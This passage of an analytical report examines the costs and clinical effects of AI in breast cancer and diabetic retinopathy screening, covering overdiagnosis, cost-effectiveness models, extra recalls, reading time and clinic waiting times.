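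Researchers can estimate how many of the extra cancers are overdiagnosed by comparing how many cancers appear later in groups screened with and without AI. Detection counts alone can't show this, because nobody can tell which early cancers would have progressed, and doctors treat nearly all of them. Suppose AI finds ten more cancers per 10,000 women. If all ten would have caused symptoms before the next screen, the AI group should have ten fewer interval cancers. If they would have grown more slowly, later screening rounds should find ten fewer. If neither number falls over several rounds, the ten were probably overdiagnosed. This comparison works only if both groups are screened the same way in later rounds, because continued use of AI in one group would keep finding extra early cancers there.

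MASAI found 14 more cancers per 10,000 women at screening. It also found about two fewer interval cancers per 10,000, though that difference could be due to chance. Later screening rounds may show how many of the other 12 cancers would have been found anyway. PRAIM's follow-up of the women whose alerts radiologists rejected may also help, because any cancers these women had went untreated. If many of them turn out to have cancer, more of the cancers found through alerts were probably dangerous.

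### The assumptions behind the economic models

Economic models compare costs with health outcomes, usually measured in quality-adjusted life years (QALYs). One QALY is a year of life in full health.

Lyth and colleagues simulated 1,000 Swedish women who have a mammogram every two years from age 40 to 74. They took detection rates from MASAI's early results and costs from Linköping University Hospital, which has used the same software since 2021. The AI costs €1.9 per examination and a recall costs €371. A radiologist costs €79 an hour and reads 29 examinations an hour, so each reading costs €2.7.

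Over the women's lifetimes, AI reduced the number of readings by 11,810. This saved €20,703, but the AI cost €20,840, so the hospital saved nothing on reading. In the model, AI still saved €59,320 and added 10.8 QALYs per 1,000 women, because earlier detection led to fewer advanced cancers and cheaper treatment.

The result depends on the assumption that every extra cancer found with AI would otherwise have been an interval cancer. AI therefore cuts interval cancers by about half in the model, whereas MASAI later recorded a 12% difference that could be due to chance. Lyth and colleagues ran 1,000 simulations with varied inputs, and AI saved money and improved health in 95% of them. But every simulation kept the assumption about interval cancers, so the 95% figure is weak evidence that the saving is real.

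They also assumed that AI would not change the recall rate. If the rate rose by 0.7 percentage points, as in AITIC, the extra recalls would cost about €30,000 at the model's prices, or half the total saving. Lyth and colleagues summarise a British model from 2023 based on the assumption that AI would find fewer cancers than two human readers. In that model, AI lowered both costs and QALYs.

In *Cost Effectiveness Analysis of an AI-Assisted Breast Cancer Screening Programme in Singapore*, Goh, Lim and colleagues (2026) modelled 10,000 women from the age of 50. They priced the AI at 5 Singapore dollars (SGD) per mammogram and each radiologist's reading at SGD 17.50, and took the costs of follow-up tests from local hospitals and published studies. The table compares AI with double reading.

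| Who reads | Specificity | False positives | QALYs gained | Change in cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two radiologists | 95.4% | 1,761 | – | – |
| AI and one radiologist | 96.8% | 1,225 | 16 | −SGD 316,000 |
| AI alone | 89.3% | 4,097 | about 72 | +SGD 1.35 million |

AI alone saved SGD 30 on every mammogram but cost more overall. Each QALY cost about SGD 18,700, well below the SGD 50,000 threshold commonly used in evaluations in Singapore. By that standard, the health gain would justify more than 2,300 extra false positives. But specificity affected the results more than any other input, and the accuracy figures come from validation studies of the software. In live use, AI can flag more women than researchers expected, as it did in London and Scotland.

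### Human, automated and semi-automated eye screening

*Artificial intelligence for teleophthalmology-based diabetic retinopathy screening in a national programme* (Xie, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) compared three ways of grading retinal photographs, using the records of 39,006 people with diabetes in Singapore. In the semi-automated method, the AI clears the photographs it classifies as normal and a human grader checks the rest. The table also includes the specificities listed in *Health Economic Considerations for the Implementation of Artificial Intelligence‐Enabled Diabetic Retinopathy Screening* (Leigh, Drinkwater and colleagues, 2025).

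| Who grades | Specificity | Needless referrals per 1,000 people without referable disease | Cost per patient per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human graders | 99.2% | 8 | US$77 |
| AI alone | 81.8% | 182 | US$66 |
| AI, with a human check of its flags | 99.6% | 4 | US$62 |

Muoio reports in *AI-augmented diabetic retinopathy screening programs cheaper than human grading* that a human grader takes about two minutes per case. Semi-automation reduced grading costs by 74%. Full automation removed almost all of them, but the extra specialist visits cost more than the remaining graders would have. Xie and colleagues caution that this cost comparison reflects wages in Singapore and might not hold elsewhere. *Artificial intelligence for telemedicine diabetic retinopathy screening* reports that grader costs, specificity and information technology costs affected the results most.

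The model also uses the same sensitivity, 89.9%, for all three versions, which assumes that graders never wrongly dismiss a correct flag from the AI. Arbiters in breast screening sometimes do, and if eye graders do too, part of the saving from semi-automation would come from failing to refer people who need treatment.

Higher specificity is not always better value. In one Chinese evaluation that Leigh, Drinkwater and colleagues review, the best value came from a sensitivity of 96.9% and a specificity of 80.3%, while the most accurate AI had 93.3% and 87.7%. The evaluation modelled 30 years and included the costs of blindness, which make missed disease expensive.

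Most of the 18 evaluations in the review left out the possibility that an immediate AI result makes patients more likely to attend a referral. Their estimates of AI's value may therefore be too low.

### Reading time saved against 70 extra recalls

AITIC's results and Linköping's prices allow a rough estimate of whether triage pays for its extra recalls. Double reading of 10,000 mammograms takes 20,000 readings, so a 63.6% reduction saves 12,720. The value of that saving depends on how fast radiologists read. Lyth and colleagues assume 29 readings an hour, while *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI in screen-reading mammograms?* (Hovda, Holen and Hofvind, 2026) assumes 60 for Norway.

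| Per 10,000 women | 29 readings an hour | 60 readings an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Reading time saved | 439 hours | 212 hours |
| Value at €79 an hour | €34,700 | €16,700 |
| AI fee at €1.9 per examination | €19,000 | €19,000 |
| Saving left to pay for recalls | €15,700 | −€2,300 |
| Break-even cost per extra recall | €224 | None |
| Cost of 70 recalls at €371 each | €26,000 | €26,000 |
| Net cost | €10,300 | €28,200 |

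At the slower reading speed, triage would pay for itself if each extra recall cost less than €224. At Linköping's price of €371, the programme would spend a net €1,000 or so for each of the ten extra cancers detected. At the faster speed, the reading time saved is worth less than the AI fee, so the programme would lose money even if recalls were free. With recalls at €371, each extra cancer would cost about €2,800. The reading time saved may be worth even less, because the average measured time in Norway was 41 seconds and low-risk images are probably quicker to read than average.

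This example applies Swedish prices to Spanish results and leaves out treatment, the women's own time and their anxiety. Lyth and colleagues put the first year of treatment for a cancer that has not spread to distant organs at about €12,650, about the same as 34 recalls. If just two of the ten extra cancers were overdiagnosed, treating them would cost more than recalling all 60 healthy women, so overdiagnosis may matter more for the budget than false alarms.

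The Córdoba programme, where AITIC took place, might cheaply avoid some of the recalls by adding a consensus meeting. Elías-Cabot and colleagues explain that it has no such meeting, so either reader can recall a woman. At Linköping, discussing a case in a consensus meeting costs €5.4. At that price, reviewing all 550 recalls per 10,000 women would cost about €3,000, which the programme would recover by avoiding eight recalls. The meeting would also have to avoid dismissing too many real cancers.

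The balance could be better or worse elsewhere. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* pooled six studies in which AI's effect on recalls ranged from a 21% fall to a 13% rise, and attributes the differences to thresholds and arbitration rather than to the algorithms. When recalls fall, as they did in Denmark, the programme saves on both readings and tests. Both can rise if AI is an additional reader, as de Vries and colleagues found in GEMINI's live workflow, and the benefit of finding extra cancers then has to justify the added readings and tests.

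### Waiting times and clinic capacity

Hovda and colleagues allow an hour of a radiologist's time for each recall. At that rate, AITIC's 70 extra recalls would take up 70 of the 212 hours saved at the Norwegian reading speed. Radiologists would still save 142 hours, even though the programme lost money.

Replacing one of two readers with AI saves about 167 hours per 10,000 women in Norway, enough to offset a rise in the recall rate of about 1.7 percentage points. A larger rise would increase the total workload. Hovda and colleagues calculate that a rise from 3.2% to 5.5% would add 4.6 years of full-time work across the country, while the AI would save 3.3. Radiologists at Norwegian breast centres spend only 9% of their working time reading mammograms, so even halving that time frees less capacity than programmes might expect.

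An hour saved on reading also can't always make up for an extra hour in the clinic. A radiologist can read mammograms whenever it suits, but a recalled woman needs an appointment, a room, equipment and other staff. Suppose a clinic can assess 500 women a year and recalls rise from 480 to 550. If it adds no appointments, 50 women will be waiting at the end of the year, and the next woman recalled will wait about five weeks longer. Patients with symptoms who use the same clinic could also wait longer.

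AI can instead help a clinic decide whom to see first. Chung and colleagues tested this at a safety-net hospital, where many patients have public insurance or none. Software called Mirai used each woman's mammogram to estimate her risk of breast cancer within a year, and the researchers set its threshold to flag the 10% at highest risk. On some days, staff offered flagged women an immediate reading and, if necessary, further tests the same day. On other days, flagged women received ordinary care and served as the comparison group.

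| Median time from mammogram | Fast track | Ordinary care |
|---|---|---|
| To the screening result | 13 minutes | 3.2 hours |
| To the end of follow-up imaging | 1.3 hours | 36 days |
| To biopsy | 20 days | 59 days |

The fast track also gave women who did not have cancer an answer sooner. Of the 30 women who completed follow-up imaging, 14 learned that they had nothing suspicious, mostly on the same day. Other women did not wait noticeably longer on fast-track days. But the study was not randomised by patient, included only six cancers in the fast-track group, and did not test whether faster diagnosis improved survival. The software also failed to flag eight of the 25 women whose cancers screening found, so the fast track would not have helped those eight women.

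Radiologists recalled 31.0% of women on the fast track, compared with 21.5% of flagged women on other days. Chung and colleagues suggest that radiologists were more willing to request more images because they knew the woman was at high risk and still in the building. Of the women recalled, 19.4% on the fast track had cancer, compared with 11.4% in the comparison group. There is therefore no sign that the additional recalls were less likely to find cancer, though the numbers are small.

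Even with this small group, five of the 31 recalled women could not have their tests the same day because the clinic lacked capacity. The threshold therefore has to fit the number of appointments available. Mirai flagged 12.7% of women, close to the planned 10%. Chung and colleagues discuss an earlier study by another team in which the AI flagged 29% of women instead of the expected 14%.
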